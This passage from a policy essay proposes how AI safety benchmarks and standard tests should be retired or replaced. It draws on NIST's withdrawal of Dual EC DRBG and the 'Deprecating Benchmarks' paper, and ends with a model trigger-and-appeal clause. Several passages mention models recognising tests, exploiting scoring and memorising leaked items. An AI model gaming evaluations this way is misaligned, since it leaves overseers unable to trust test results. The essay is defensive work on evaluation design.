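| 2006 | Published the standard containing the method |
| 10 September 2013 | Advised everyone to stop using the method and reopened the standard for comment |
| 21 April 2014 | Published a draft without it and told suppliers not to wait for the final text |
| During 2014 | Stopped testing products' versions of the method |
| June 2015 | Published the final revision without it |

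Within days of the news, NIST (2013) issued a bulletin that "strongly" recommended against using the method while it looked into the concerns. The formal removal took 21 months, and NIST planned no transition period after it, according to its history of the standard. Suppliers could switch quickly because three approved methods remained, and most of the affected products already contained more than one generator, as NIST (2014) pointed out. Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015), in *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators*, recommend keeping several approved methods for this reason.

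NIST's earlier conduct was much less impressive. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), a frank account by a NIST cryptographer, describes how people spotted the possible back door while the standard was still a draft. NIST relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked and played down outside criticism. A member of the editing committee also championed the method, and the committee wanted existing products to comply. The standard included a way to generate safe constants, but apparently nobody used it. NIST left the method approved for seven years, even though it was able to warn people off a bad method within days. It has since promised to answer every public comment openly, and planned to accept comments at any time instead of only during consultations.

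NIST acted before anyone had proved that the back door existed, partly because the public had lost confidence in the method. A supplier whose product depended on the method could reasonably have called the decision unfair. The harm was small only because other methods were available. A committee that sets AI safety tests could likewise approve three tests and suspend any one of them, but developers would then choose the easiest. To prevent this, an assessor should draw lots to decide which test each system takes.

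### A procedure for retiring AI benchmarks

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*. To deprecate a benchmark is to tell people to stop using it for current and future models. The paper gives seven reasons for doing so:

| Criterion | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are close to the maximum | The academic exam MMLU |
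| Contamination | Models have memorised the questions | Leaked test data |
| Statistical bias | Unbalanced questions reward a shortcut | A fault detector that always answers "no fault" |
| Annotation errors | The answer key is wrong | Errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions examined |
| Obsolete task | The task no longer matters | Unscrambling letters, as a test of reasoning |
| Invalid assumptions | A simplification no longer holds | Finding one fact in a long text, when real users need several |
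| Semantic drift | Words or labels have changed their meaning | Old data that no longer fits current language |

San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no numerical thresholds because they want the criteria to develop like case law, through precedent and experience. That is sensible for researchers, who can argue about a benchmark indefinitely. But a regulator who wants to end a test's legal effect needs numerical thresholds, because developers will contest every case that lacks them.

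The list also suits leaderboards better than tests with a pass mark, where saturation may only mean that every product is good enough. The list isn't meant to be complete, but it leaves out evaluation awareness and models that exploit the scoring, which are probably the hardest kinds of gaming to fix.

The procedure has three phases. In the assessment phase, the benchmark's developers or an outside body regularly check it against the criteria and decide whether to retire all or part of it. Removing leaked questions may be enough to deal with contamination, but an obsolete task usually means retiring the whole benchmark. The reporting phase produces a document that gives the reasons, a timetable and any alternatives, and explains how to read old results and how researchers and investigators can still use the benchmark. In the notification phase, the responsible body publishes the decision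 where the benchmark first appeared, clearly marks the old version and contacts the benchmark's most important users.

Outsiders need the power to retire benchmarks because some have no one left to maintain them, and AI companies have little reason to give up tests that make their models look good. San Joaquin and colleagues balance this power with an appeals process. At a minimum, the process should name a contact person, set a timetable for a decision and let developers propose partial retirement instead. Independent experts should sit on a review board. In one of the paper's imagined cases, a safety institute urgently retires a flawed chemistry benchmark before telling the university group that wrote it. The group appeals and repairs the benchmark, and the institute then directs users to the new version.

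For the EU, the paper proposes that the AI Office keep a list of deprecated benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. The office would read developers' reports and the research literature, consult experts and test models itself. It would tell national authorities about deprecated benchmarks on a regular schedule, or immediately if the flaw was serious. Developers selling models in the EU would have to update their published documentation by a date the office set. The paper also proposes that regulators discourage deprecated benchmarks as a compliance requirement, possibly to the point of blocking access to models tested on them.

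The AI Office could do much of this now for general-purpose models, whose developers have no presumption of conformity to lose. Listing a test from a harmonised standard would be less effective, because it wouldn't remove the standard's citation. But a government could save much of the work of a formal objection by attaching the office's report.

The paper's partly fictional sample reports also show how hard it is to name a good replacement. One, dated May 2025, retires part of the original SWE-bench over six months because human reviewers had filtered out 68.3% of its samples. It recommends SWE-bench Verified instead, which OpenAI abandoned nine months later.

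### Secrecy, comparability and cost

A committee could combine several of these designs, but some conflict, most clearly when questions are kept secret. After *Public.Resource.Org*, secret questions are safer outside the text of a cited standard, but critics need to see questions to find faulty ones. A reasonable compromise is to publish each batch once it is out of use. The body holding the questions could also publish a digital fingerprint of each batch before using it, so that anyone could later check that the published questions were the real ones. A developer who had failed on a faulty question would still have to wait until publication to find out.

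Rules that let developers choose their own test methods make products hard to compare. If one developer measures how often its system changes a decision and another measures how often reviewers disagree with its system, a hospital choosing between the two learns little from the results. Changing the questions every month also makes results harder to compare, though less so, because one month's questions may be easier than another's. Examination boards deal with this by reusing some questions from one sitting to the next, and AI testers could do the same with questions that are still secret.

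A badly designed rule hurts small firms most. Under an open method, they must devise a test and defend it, probably without the evaluation team that a large developer employs. China's prescribed method is clearer but still takes a lot of work. If grading an answer takes three minutes, a sample of 1,000 takes 50 hours, on top of writing the question bank and updating it every month. Having one independent body write and grade the questions for everyone would be cheaper. However, a shared bank is also a better target, because anyone who obtains it can prepare for every test that uses it.

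### A model clause

The following clause is meant for a standard whose questions ("items") come from an independent body (the "keeper"). The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Trigger.** Anyone may report that the test has stopped working. If the report includes evidence from new items, the keeper shall test the systems concerned on two fresh batches of 1,000 items within 30 days. The trigger applies if systems from at least two developers passed the current test but score below the pass mark on both batches, each time by more than chance would explain, and a reference system built before the current items existed shows no similar fall.
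2. **Interim measure.** Within 14 days of the trigger, the keeper shall replace the current items with reserve items of equal difficulty. New systems shall use the reserve items at once. Systems already on the market shall pass them within 90 days.
3. **Deadline.** Within 12 months of the trigger, the committee shall publish a revised test or explain publicly why the reserve items are enough. If it does neither, passing the test shall no longer count as evidence of conformity.
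4. **Appeal.** A developer, or whoever made the report, may appeal within 30 days of the keeper's decision to three independent experts, who shall decide within 60 days. The interim measure stays in force unless they suspend it.

The invented CV-screening test from the section on formal objections makes a good trial. Its three products scored about 91% on new pairs, well below the pass mark of 98%, and the older product showed no similar fall. On 1,000 pairs, chance would move a score of 91% by only about 1.8 points either way, so the trigger would apply. If the authority sent its report to the keeper on 1 September 2028, the dates would compare like this:

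| Step | Under the clause | At the pace of the first phone objection |
|---|---|---|
| The old pairs stop counting for new products | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Existing products must pass new pairs | January 2029 | No date set |
| A revised test is due | October 2029 | February 2032 |

The main objection to the clause is that it gives developers less time to argue before an interim measure takes effect. But if the measure is a mistake, an honest developer only has to go through a retest, and its product stays on sale. Mistakes should also be rare under the clause. A product exactly on the pass mark has about a 2.5% chance of scoring significantly below it on one batch, and about a 0.06% chance of doing so on two. A rival trying to cause trouble would succeed only if the product scored significantly below the pass mark in the keeper's own tests.

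The threat at the end of the third paragraph is harsh, because an idle committee could leave everyone without a recognised test. It is there because delay currently helps the companies that rely on a bad test, and some of their engineers sit on the committee. The threat would give those engineers a reason to finish the revision.

A product that recognises tests would not set off the trigger, because the reserve pairs still look like a test. The clause would need a second trigger based on ordinary use. This is fairly simple for CV screening, because an authority can change the layout of real applications and run them through the live product. A chatbot's safety is much harder to check this way, and the model might recognise all of the keeper's reserve items as tests.

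The Commission also might not cite a standard with such a clause, because the keeper could change the items after officials had approved the text. The committee could answer that the text still fixes how the keeper writes the items, how difficult they are and what counts as a pass. If that didn't persuade the Commission, it could set similar conditions in its own decision to cite the standard, much as it added a condition on distance to the phone standard in 2016. Either way, somebody has to write and pay for the reserve items before the test takes effect. The committee should decide who will do this while developers are still waiting for the standard, because they will be less willing to pay once they have passed the test.
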